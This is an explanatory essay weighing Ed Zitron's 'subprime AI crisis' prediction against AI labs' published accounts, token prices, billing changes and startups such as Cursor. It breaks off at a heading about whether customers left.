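# Ed Zitron's "Subprime AI Crisis" Argument

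## What did Zitron argue in September 2024?

In September 2024, the technology writer Ed Zitron predicted a "subprime AI crisis" in the generative AI business. He argued that the companies behind the leading models were selling access to them far below cost, that thousands of other companies had built products that relied on those prices, and that many would be in trouble once the prices rose. The name alludes to the American mortgage crisis, in which home loans with low introductory rates reset to payments that many borrowers could not afford.

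Zitron writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and runs a public relations firm, EZPR, whose clients include AI companies (Craggs, 2026, *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a Wired profile). He said in a Carnegie Endowment interview, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), that he began looking into AI finances after OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The turning point came in mid-2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year.

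### How money moves through the industry

AI labs train their own large models and sell access to them. The two that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both rent computing power from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. In 2024 OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic had deals with Amazon and Google. The labs use the rented chips (GPUs) to train new models and to run finished ones when requests come in, which is called inference.

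Labs sell inference to the public by monthly subscription and to other companies through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of a word, according to *The Subprime AI Crisis Is Here*, Zitron's 2026 sequel in Where's Your Ed At. Many of these customers are AI startups whose products run on a lab's model. They buy tokens by the million and mostly charge their own users a flat monthly fee.

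A startup that pays for an AI model by the token but charges a flat fee can lose money on heavy users. In September 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, one of its main models. At that price, a startup with a $20 monthly subscription would lose money on any user who used more than about 1.3 million tokens a month, or a million words, even before paying its employees. Users never see the token count and have no reason to limit their use.

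A subsidy can enter at several points. The startup can charge customers less than it pays for tokens, the lab can charge less than it pays for computing, and the hyperscaler can rent chips to the lab for less than other customers pay. Zitron's 2024 essay is about the lab and the hyperscaler. He wrote about the startups' losses at length in 2026.

### The argument

Zitron, in *The Subprime AI Crisis*, spread his case over more than 8,000 words, a good deal of them invective about the people who run technology companies. Put in order, it goes like this:

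1. OpenAI and Anthropic set their prices to win customers, with little regard to covering costs.
2. Investors and hyperscalers fill the gap with cash, cloud credits and cheap computing.
3. Thousands of companies build products on those prices, almost all of them using GPT or Claude.
4. The losses outgrow the funding, and the labs raise prices or bring out new products at steep rates.
5. Customers who never saw much benefit stop paying, and startups used to the discount cannot afford to operate.
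6. Revenue falls for the labs and then for the hyperscalers, which puts more pressure on prices.

Zitron described the later steps in two different orders. In one passage, losses force the labs to raise prices, which drives customers away. In another, businesses finish their trials of AI, find little use for it and cancel, and the lost revenue forces the labs to charge more. He cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. The two versions can reinforce each other, but they need different evidence because only the first depends on a subsidy. The second would hurt the labs even if they were covering their costs.

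Zitron also considered whether startups could switch to cheaper providers running Llama, a model that Meta gives away. He doubted that this would help, since he found it hard to believe that those providers did not have the same trouble making a profit.

### The evidence he had

Most of his financial figures came from The Information. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* summarises the main report: OpenAI expected to spend up to $7 billion on training and inference in 2024 and up to $1.5 billion on staff, against revenue of $3.5 to $4.5 billion, leaving a loss of as much as $5 billion. Nearly $4 billion of the spending went on Microsoft's servers.

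Zitron put great weight on the price of those servers. He wrote that OpenAI paid $1.30 per GPU per hour, while other customers paid $3.40 to $4. That comparison favors his case, because $3.40 is the pay-as-you-go rate and a customer spending billions would presumably sign a long contract. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a summary of the same reporting, lists OpenAI's rate for an eight-GPU server as $10.30 an hour, against public prices of $13.64 on a three-year plan and $27.20 for pay-as-you-go customers. OpenAI's discount from the three-year price was about a quarter. Zitron's own guess that OpenAI would otherwise have paid "more like $6 billion" fits the three-year price much better than the $3.40 rate, which would imply over $10 billion.

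Zitron's figure for Anthropic is less reliable. He projected that the company would lose $2.7 billion in 2024, but according to The Decoder, that was the amount Anthropic expected to spend, with revenue between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's. If so, the loss would have been nearer $2 billion, still very large for a company of its size.

Zitron's best evidence of weak demand was Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and the rest of the 365 suite. The Information had reported that customers were paying for it on 0.1% to 1% of 440 million seats. Copilot cost $30 a month per person on top of the existing subscription, and one company testing it told the site that most people did not find it very valuable yet.

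Zitron gave two examples of rising prices. Salesforce, which sells business software, was charging $2 per conversation for its Agentforce product. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, at three times GPT-4o's price for input and four times its price for output. OpenAI also billed customers for the intermediate steps, which they could not see. Both products were new, though, so neither example shows a company raising the price of something customers already relied on. Better evidence of that came within two weeks, when Fortune (2024), citing investor documents that the New York Times had seen, reported that OpenAI planned to raise the price of a ChatGPT subscription from $20 to $22 by the end of the year and to $44 over the following five years.

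### Ten to a hundred times

Zitron hypothesised "a ten-to-a-hundred-times increase in the price of API calls" if the labs charged something close to their actual costs, though he added that "it's impossible to say how much without the actual numbers".

Zitron's own figures don't support even a tenfold price increase. OpenAI's expected costs for 2024, including training and salaries, were about $8.5 billion. To cover them with $3.5 to $4.5 billion of revenue, OpenAI would have had to raise all its prices by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4, assuming no customers left. Zitron's later writing points to the same ratio, since MetaFilter's *It's only making a few people money, and they're mostly bad* (2024), a forum post about his October essays, puts OpenAI's costs at roughly $2.35 per dollar of revenue. If Microsoft had charged $3.40 to $4 per GPU-hour for everything, including training, the factor would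 be between four and seven. OpenAI may have been underpricing the API much more than its subscriptions, but Zitron offered no evidence of that, and nothing supports the hundredfold end of the range.

A company's total loss also reveals little about whether it loses money on each request. In October, TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* described investor documents that again projected a $5 billion loss for 2024, but with $3 billion spent on training and only $2 billion on inference, half the inference figure Zitron had used. There was little progress on whether the labs sold inference itself at a loss until the company accounts of 2026.

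### Four premises

The forecast needs four things to be true, and any one of them could fail while the others held.

- The labs sell below cost. If they don't, there is no hidden price waiting to appear.
- Customers get little value. If they get a lot, the labs can charge more and keep most of them. Zitron wrote that he had searched since March 2024 for a company whose profits had truly benefited from generative AI and had not found one.
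- The technology has stopped improving. Zitron held that large language models had "effectively plateaued" and that nobody had managed to make them more efficient. Better models would give customers a reason to pay more, and cheaper ones would close the gap without any price rise.
- Investors will lose patience. OpenAI, on his account, had to keep raising more money than any startup in history, from backers whose contract advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

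The third premise has held up worst. Zitron based it partly on the claim that the labs were running out of text to train on, which he also made in Where's Your Ed At's *Bubble Trouble*, but models kept improving. In 2026, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu reports from his own work that models can now write a complete text-search engine with minutes of human attention, and he thinks that an engine of this kind would once have cost over a million dollars in expert labour. The fourth premise did not hold in the short run either. Within weeks of the essay, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round, which TheWrap called the largest venture capital round in history.

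Zitron's 2024 argument depends on what the product is worth to customers as well as on the finances. In step 5, customers leave when the price rises, which they would do only if the product weren't worth the higher price to them. In 2025, however, when Carnegie interviewer Jon Bateman asked whether a person had to think poorly of the technology to believe in the bubble, Zitron answered that the financial side "just overrides any hope there is".

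### The deadline

Zitron expected Wall Street to begin punishing the big technology companies in the third or fourth quarter of 2024, "or even Q1 2025", because their spending on data centres would not have produced enough AI revenue. The companies would then either cut that spending or, as he feared, lay off staff elsewhere to keep it going. He thought tens of thousands of people could lose their jobs.

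AI shares did have a bad week in that period. On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, unsettled the industry with a model that rivalled the American ones and cost far less to make. But a cheaper competitor is close to the opposite of the problem Zitron described, a technology that nobody can make more efficient. By Luu's figures, revenue at Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft rose between 14% and 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and operating profit rose by at least 15% each year. Those totals don't isolate AI revenue, so they can't show that Zitron was wrong about its size, but they show little sign of the punishment he predicted.

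### The word "subprime", and the first readers

In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, Zitron used "subprime" to describe an industry that had come to depend on "a technology sold at a vastly-discounted rate". He did not discuss home loans, introductory rates or the banks that held the debt. His closest reference to 2008 was a remark that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had lost nearly five times the peak value of Lehman Brothers in one day's trading, and he said the comparison ended there. He worked out the parallel with adjustable-rate mortgages only in later essays.

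Readers began debating Zitron's analogy at once. On 17 September 2024, Gerald Bostock (2024) posted *The Subprime AI Crisis* on the discussion site MetaFilter, where it drew 83 replies. One commenter asked whether $20 a month was "the teaser rate", the mortgage trade's term for a low opening rate. Another called the analogy stupid because financiers had made their money from mortgages in a different way. A third accepted that investors might be wasting capital but did not see the kind of debt that had made 2008 dangerous to everyone else.

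Much of the thread was favorable, and some commenters were already worrying about the layoffs. The objections are more useful, and several still hold up. One commenter pointed out that Uber and Lyft had also sold rides below cost, then raised fares, and were still in business. Others wrote that better algorithms alone had cut the cost of inference tenfold in two years, and that Zitron had ignored the freely available models and the efficiency gains made by the people working on them. Another quoted OpenAI's count of 11 million paying subscribers, which counts against the claim that nobody wants the product.

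The cost claim met less resistance elsewhere. In *What happens when the free trial period of GenAI is over?*, Carrigan (2024) called Zitron "undoubtedly correct" that the software ran at a huge and unsustainable loss, but doubted that the bubble would simply burst. In October, the podcast Bitcoin Audible spent an hour on the essay in *Ai Read_012* (2024).

A year later, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made a stronger version of the argument. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, published on his blog Pluralistic on 27 September 2025, he credited Zitron with the phrase "dogshit unit-economics" and contrasted AI with Amazon and the early web, which became more profitable as they added customers. He wrote that each new AI customer makes the companies lose more money. A $5 billion annual loss that includes $3 billion of training cannot establish this, because the claim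 is about the cost of serving one more person.

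## Are AI models sold for less than they cost to run?

An AI lab can lose billions of dollars a year and still make money on every request it answers, because much of its spending goes on models it has yet to release. People on both sides of the debate tend to run three claims together:

- Serving customers costs a lab more than they pay.
- Labs replace their models before those models have earned back their development costs.
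- The lab as a whole spends more than it takes in.

Growth increases a lab's losses only if serving customers costs more than they pay. A lab that makes money on each request but loses it on research still depends on investors, but each new customer reduces its losses. In 2024 the evidence consisted of leaks and forecasts. Two sets of company accounts that became public in 2026 are much better evidence.

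### OpenAI's accounts

Zitron was the first to report OpenAI's accounts. In June, he published the main figures from audited documents in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), and the Financial Times independently verified them.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
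| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The company as a whole loses money. Zitron's essay used a forecast loss of $5 billion for 2024, but the operating loss was $8.78 billion.

Zitron's headline figure for OpenAI in 2025 was a net loss of $38.5 billion, almost twice the operating loss. The difference has little to do with selling AI. Some investors held interests that convert into shares, and some held warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. When a company's value rises, these claims become worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. OpenAI recorded $41.55 billion of these losses in the year it became a for-profit company. With the operating loss, interest and other small items included, the total loss was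 $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of that to holders of minority stakes, which left $38.5 billion.

Cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing the service, is the most relevant line for the price of AI. OpenAI's was lower than its revenue in both 2024 and 2025, giving gross margins of 28% and 43%. On these figures, OpenAI sold its services for more than they cost to run.

It is unclear where OpenAI books the computing that free ChatGPT users consume. A company can reasonably call that marketing, but moving it out of cost of revenue would make its margin look better. Even if the entire marketing budget was spent on serving free users, OpenAI roughly broke even on service. Service would then have cost $13.2 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.1 billion, and $3.8 billion in 2024 against $3.7 billion. Only $527 million of the 2025 bill from Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier,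 went to the marketing line.

The accounts are also hard to reconcile with Zitron's 2026 sequel in Where's Your Ed At, published that spring, which said that OpenAI had made $4.3 billion in revenue through September 2025 and spent $8.67 billion on inference alone. The revenue figure can be right only if OpenAI took in $8.8 billion in the last three months of the year. The inference figure is larger than the whole year's cost of revenue. It could still be accurate if OpenAI booked several billion dollars of inference as research, and labs do run their models heavily while developing new ones. But that kind of inference isn't a cost of serving customers.

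### How far would prices have to rise?

OpenAI would have had to charge 3.4 times as much in 2024 (12.48 divided by 3.70) and 2.6 times as much in 2025 (34 divided by 13.07) to cover every cost in the table, assuming it lost no customers. It spent $3.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked*, gives the spending as $2.37 and $1.60, but those are the losses per dollar of revenue.

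Both results are well below the tenfold to hundredfold increase Zitron had hypothesised. He could fairly reply that the costs were too low because Microsoft discounted its chips. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, for research as well as service, were $17.2 billion in 2025. At Zitron's undiscounted rate of $3.40 to $4 per GPU-hour, instead of $1.30, they would have been $45 to $53 billion, and OpenAI's prices would have had to be 4.7 to 5.3 times as high. At Microsoft's three-year contract price, OpenAI's prices would have had to be about 3 times as high.

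This estimate is rough because it applies 2024 rental rates to a 2025 bill, part of which may not be for chips. Still, it is hard to get a tenfold increase with this method. Even if all of OpenAI's research and service spending in 2024, including salaries, had gone to computing bought at the deepest discount Zitron cited, prices would have had to rise about ninefold.

A loss of customers could more plausibly push prices up to Zitron's lower figure. When customers leave, the cost of serving them goes too, but the research bill stays, and fewer people are left to pay it. If OpenAI had lost half of its 2025 business, the remaining customers would have had to pay about 4.6 times as much. If it had lost nearly four fifths, they would have had to pay ten times as much. So Zitron's lower figure is possible, but only if demand collapses. All these figures are averages across the API and subscriptions.

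### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures became public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended a week later to add the third quarter. The annual accounts in it are audited, but the 2026 quarterly figures are not. The figures below come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). First-quarter compute is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

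| 2026, billions of dollars | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

As Sacra points out, the compute line covers more than customers' requests. If revenue exceeds everything Anthropic spends on computing, it must also exceed the part spent on serving customers. Even if all of that spending had gone to answering requests and none to training, Anthropic would have kept 52 cents of each revenue dollar after computing in the second quarter and 42 cents in the third. The compute line excludes some costs of service, such as customer support and the share that cloud partners keep, but second-quarter revenue covered those too, along with research and salaries.

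So in 2026 Anthropic did not sell inference at a loss, at least at the prices it pays for computing. The figures available a year earlier did not support that conclusion. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic took in $2.5 billion and spent $4.4 billion on compute. That gap is consistent with Zitron's claim, but spending on training could also explain it.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term supply, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without the donation charge, the quarter would have shown a profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding the expensive computing is harder to justify, because Anthropic bought it to keep up with its growth.

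Commentators drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's first-half figures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable and cites $3.9 billion of positive cash flow. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) calls it a bank with "a money-losing AI side gig", since it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash and lost about $700 million on operations. Much of the disagreement is over pay in shares, which uses no cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the half year, which excludes that pay and some other non-cash items.

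Shares given to employees are a real cost to the other owners, so the unadjusted operating result is the better test. By that measure, Anthropic came close to breaking even, losing $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. Prices 4% higher would have covered every operating cost, again assuming no customers left.

Anthropic's suppliers could be subsidising it, as Microsoft subsidised OpenAI. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company does not disclose how much it pays each cloud partner. There is no evidence that Anthropic was getting all its computing at half price, but if it was, it would have needed to charge about 1.6 times as much to cover the full cost.

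### What the 85% margin can mean

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, in The Information, presents a much higher figure as an answer to people who doubt the business. If the 85% margin describes the whole company, it must leave out more than two thirds of the compute bill, because compute took at least 48 cents of every revenue dollar in each quarter of 2026. Training is the obvious omission. Computing for free users may also be left out, and counting it would lower the margin.

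Gross margin can also leave out payments to cloud partners. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the S-1 became public, explains that Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue and books the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense rather than a direct cost. If partners kept a fifth of those sales, a hypothetical figure, counting their share as a direct cost would lower the gross margin by about eight percentage points.

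Outsiders can't answer this by starting from the cost of a single request, because Strauss and O'Reilly found neither token volumes nor cost per token in the filing. The 85% is best read as an upper limit on what Anthropic keeps after the cost of serving paying customers. The 42% to 52% left after all computing costs is close to a lower limit.

### Eight dollars of tokens for one dollar

Since 2024 Zitron's main evidence of a subsidy has come from subscribers. He wrote in Where's Your Ed At that Anthropic had until recently let them burn "upwards of $8 in compute for every dollar" they paid, and elsewhere in the same essay he gave a range of $3 to $13 for Anthropic and OpenAI together. These figures value a subscriber's tokens at list price, the price an API customer would pay. List price includes the lab's margin, so the cost to the lab is lower:

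- At a 50% margin, $8 of tokens costs the lab $4 to serve, and it loses $3 for every dollar the subscriber pays.
- At an 85% margin, the same tokens cost $1.20, and it loses 20 cents.

A lab with a 50% margin breaks even on a subscriber who uses $2 of tokens for every dollar they pay. With an 85% margin, it breaks even at about $6.70.

Zitron insists that the price of a token is different from the cost of serving it. He doubts, for instance, that lower running costs explain why OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% soon after Anthropic released a competing model. He is right about the distinction, but it also means that list prices can't be used to measure the cost of serving subscribers.

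Zitron's examples are also atypical users, including a ChatGPT subscriber who used $2,192 of tokens on a $200 plan and Claude users who complained about hitting their limits. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares the business to an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which makes money on typical customers but loses it on those who eat the most. Zitron's essay dismisses a similar comparison to gym memberships with a joke about tasers, without giving an argument.

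Less is known about the average subscriber. When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in March 2026, it expected 7% of users to reach them. That suggests heavy use is concentrated in a small group, though someone can be a heavy user without reaching a limit.

Anthropic's accounts limit how much the average subscriber could have cost to serve. In the first nine months of 2026, subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, and Anthropic's whole compute bill was $18.8 billion. If the average subscriber had cost $4 per dollar paid, subscriptions alone would have needed almost $28 billion of computing. If usage-based customers were served at a 50% margin, they would have taken up $13.2 billion of the bill, leaving $5.6 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent nothing on training, the average subscriber could then have used at most about $1.60 of tokens,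 at usage-based prices, per dollar paid, which is below the break-even point.

At an 85% margin, the average subscriber could use $8 of tokens per dollar paid, but subscriptions, the smaller part of the business, would then lose 20 cents per dollar of revenue. The calculation assumes that the margin is the same for subscribers and API customers, and that API customers pay roughly list price. It also covers only 2026, while Zitron's $8 figure is based on earlier, looser usage limits.

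The labs do lose money on their heaviest users. Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Anthropic's, claimed that Anthropic once allowed $5,000 worth of tokens a month on a $200 plan. Even at an 85% margin, serving those tokens would cost Anthropic $750, so a lab has good reason to tighten its limits regardless of what it earns on other users.

### Paying for the next model

Zitron wrote in the spring of 2026, before either set of accounts was public, that there was no proof the labs made money on inference. That was fair given the evidence people were citing to him, which consisted of Altman's word and a 50% gross margin that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered as a "stylized fact" and said wasn't about Anthropic. Now that the accounts are public, the objection no longer holds, at least for Anthropic in 2026.

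His other reply has held up better. To people who say the labs would be profitable without training, he answers that training is a permanent operating expense, because a lab that stops making new models will not stay in business. Edwards similarly argues that research would be the hardest budget for OpenAI to cut, because AI companies keep their customers only by having the best models. In 2025 OpenAI had $5.6 billion left after paying the direct cost of its service, enough to pay for 29% of its research and development.

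A single year's accounts can make a lab's finances look worse than they are, because much of its research spending goes into models that will earn money later. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model. The next year, it earns $2 billion from that model after the cost of running it, and spends $5 billion developing a successor. The lab reports a loss in both years, although the first model earned twice what it cost to develop.

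A fairer test is to follow one model from development to retirement. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 using public information. According to The Argument, Epoch found that OpenAI made money serving GPT-5 but replaced the model before it had earned back its development cost. This is an outside estimate for a single model, but it is a better argument for worrying about OpenAI than the claim that every request loses money. The Argument makes the same criticism of Zitron, who can't use the finding because he denies that serving the model was profitable.

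The distinction matters most if investors stop funding the labs. A lab that lost money on every request would have to raise prices or shut down. One that made money on requests could stop training and keep selling its current model, though perhaps only until a rival released a better one. GPT-5 was soon superseded, which suggests that this would not take long.

Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026 show that a lab can pay for its research out of sales for at least three months. Later results will be harder to compare with these because the way Anthropic records its computing costs is changing. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity became available, but now increasingly leases the equipment, which spreads the cost over time.

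## Did prices rise, and did startups and customers suffer?

Many customers did end up paying more for AI, as Zitron predicted, but a lab can bring that about without touching its prices. A bill can grow in four ways:

- The lab raises its list price per million tokens.
- The lab tightens a rate limit, the cap on how much a subscriber may use in a given period, so the same fee buys less.
- The seller replaces a flat monthly fee with metered billing.
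- A newer model uses more tokens for the same task.

Zitron counts all four as price rises, and they all feel that way to customers. His prediction held up well for metered billing but poorly for list prices.

### List prices

The table gives input and output prices per million tokens. The 2024 figures come from The Decoder, the developer Simon Willison's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and AnotherWrapper's *o1-preview Pricing* (2026). The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's price list, Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the tracker UsagePricing (2026), the engineer David Rosenthal's *Portents Of Doom* (2026) on DSHR's Blog, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

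| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o: $5 / $15 (August version: $2.50 / $10) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: $3 / $15 |
| September 2024, dearest | o1-preview: $15 / $60 | Claude 3 Opus: $15 / $75 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4: $2.50 / $15 | |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5: $5 / $30 | Opus 4.7: $5 / $25 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $50 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
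| November 2026, mid-priced | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | Sonnet 5.5: $2 / $10 |

By the autumn of 2026, customers who wanted OpenAI's best general model were paying much more. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra cost eight times as much for input and five times as much for output, though its successor was 20% cheaper. The price of Anthropic's most expensive model fell by almost half over the two years, and its mid-priced Sonnet line became a third cheaper.

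These models are very different products, though, and the price of a given level of ability fell steeply. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on one test, LifeVal, at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI chose that test, but outside estimates also show steep declines. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* collects several: the investment firm a16z estimated the fall at about tenfold a year, Epoch AI at fiftyfold, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index found a 280-fold drop for models as good as GPT-3.5.

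A startup whose product works well enough with a model as good as last year's has therefore seen its costs fall sharply. Zitron replies that users demand the newest model for the same monthly fee and abandon any service that lacks it. He is probably right about coding tools, and the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra shows how expensive meeting that demand can be.

The average price businesses paid for AI fell during 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, based on data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Both prices are far below the list prices of leading models, probably because models re-read the same stored text many times during long tasks, at a steep discount. Anthropic cut its charge for re-reading by 75% in September, according to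 Axios. The average also fell partly because customers switched to cheaper models. The leading models' share of use on Ramp dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

Higher token counts can cancel out a price cut. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so a customer could pay up to 35% more at an unchanged list price. Zitron regards models that use more tokens as the main hidden price rise, and his argument had some merit for models that reason at length. OpenAI's latest releases go the other way. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

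### From flat fees to meters

Companies changed how they billed much more than they changed their list prices. In the table below, the events up to the Claude peak-hour limits come from Zitron's *Where's Your Ed At*. The later ones come from *The Subsidy Era*, a slide deck (Krauspe, 2026), except for Anthropic's enterprise change, which comes from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group concerned with technology spending.

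| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Priority tiers: more reliable service for API customers who pay extra |
| June 2025 | Replit (coding tool) | Price depends on the effort a task takes |
| Summer 2025 | Cursor (coding tool) | Token prices plus 20% replace a price per request |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Weekly limits for Claude subscribers |
| October 2025 | Augment Code (coding tool) | Credits replace a price per message |
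| February 2026 | Perplexity (AI search) | Much lower limits on searches and research reports |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Tighter limits at peak hours |
| March 2026 | Google | Credits replace quotas in its coding tool Antigravity |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Its coding tool Codex counts tokens instead of messages |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Enterprise customers pay a fee per seat plus all their tokens |
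| June 2026 | GitHub | All plans for its coding assistant Copilot charge by use |

Zitron dates the start of the crisis to the priority tiers, which he says immediately raised costs for startups such as Cursor. These tiers are optional, and customers who can tolerate slower service at busy times still pay the standard price. But a company whose users wait for each answer may have little choice but to pay for the faster service, which OpenAI lists at double the standard rate.

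Zitron's best evidence comes from coding tools. One Augment Code customer used $15,000 of tokens on a $250 monthly plan, which no seller can offer for long. *AI's Affordability Crisis* (Rosenthal, DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes Zitron's report, based on leaked Microsoft documents, that the weekly cost of running Copilot had nearly doubled since January. Copilot then moved to metered billing, much as Zitron's 2024 essay would have predicted. The FinOps Foundation also calls Anthropic's enterprise change the end of a "subsidy phase".

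Zitron treats any further tightening by the labs as a sign that they are short of cash. A shortage of chips explains the Claude limits at least as well. Anthropic doubled its off-peak limits for two weeks in March, just before tightening its peak-hour limits. Zitron thinks this was a trick to hide how much access subscribers were losing. But a company desperate to save money would be unlikely to give away extra computing, while a company short of chips would have reason to do so at quiet times, to draw users away from busy ones. Krauspe notes that in April Anthropic told Fortune compute was "a constraint across the entire industry".

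Individual subscribers suffered less than companies. OpenAI had planned to raise the price of a ChatGPT subscription, but Zitron's own essay from the spring of 2026 still lists it at $20, alongside an $8 plan. Rosenthal cites a test by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which ran coding tasks until it hit the limits of the $200 plans. At list price, the tokens it used were worth $8,000 at Anthropic and $14,000 at OpenAI, so the heaviest users could still get a very large discount after a year of tighter limits. However, when Anthropic launched its newest model, Fable 5, in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, noted that subscribers might have to pay extra for usage credits to use it after 23 June.

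### Cursor

In July 2025, Zitron used Cursor as his test case in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*. He conceded that developers liked the product and that it had grown by word of mouth. That made it a fair test, because if the best startups could not survive a rise in model costs, the others were unlikely to.

By Zitron's account, Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer, and Anthropic also sold a rival product, Claude Code, on subscriptions that Cursor could not match. Anthropic could therefore raise Cursor's costs and undersell it at the same time. Zitron calculated that even after the new pricing, Cursor's $60 plan came with about $70 of tokens and its $200 plan with $400.

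Customers complained about the change, but the business kept growing. Cursor's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) went like this:

| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | $48 million |
| March 2025 | $200 million |
| June 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | $1 billion |
| March 2026 | $2 billion |

Sales quadrupled in the nine months after the price change. Some customers may well have left, but new business more than made up for any lost sales.

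Sales growth is little evidence of whether Cursor could pay its model bills. The company had raised $3.36 billion from investors by the spring of 2026, including $2.3 billion after the price change. Cursor told Forbes that its enterprise customers were profitable. Zitron did not believe it, because several such customers had told him they could use $2 or $3 of tokens for each dollar they paid. If those figures use list prices, they may overstate Cursor's costs, as discussed earlier, but by less here because a startup buying from a lab pays close to list price. Cursor's best way to reduce its bills was to include generous use of its own model, Composer, in its plans, since it does not have to buy the requests Composer handles from Anthropic.

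Zitron wrote in 2026 that Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, was too large for another company to buy and too weak to go public. Luu reports that it sold for $60 billion, about 30 times its annualised revenue in March. Zitron was wrong that Cursor couldn't be sold, but he could still be right about its costs, since a buyer may pay for growth and cover the losses itself.

### Other startups

Zitron's 2026 account describes startups that raised prices, lowered limits or dropped features. Augment Code, for instance, planned to remove its auto-complete. The software company Notion raised the price of its business plan from $15 to $20 a month to pay for AI features, and its profit margin still fell. But Zitron names no startup that closed because of model costs. Some may have, since small companies often fail without anyone writing about them, but a wave of failures among well-known startups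 would probably have been noticed.

The clearest example in Zitron's account of a product shut down over running costs is OpenAI's video generator, Sora. OpenAI closed it in March 2026 and also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora cost $1 million a day to run, while Forbes estimated about $15 million a day.

Investors may only have postponed the predicted failures. Harvey, which makes an AI tool for lawyers, raised $200 million at a valuation of $11 billion while its annualised revenue was $190 million. A startup with this much funding can absorb higher model costs for years, so the 2024 prediction that startups could not operate at higher prices has not really been tested at the companies with the most money.

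### Did customers leave?

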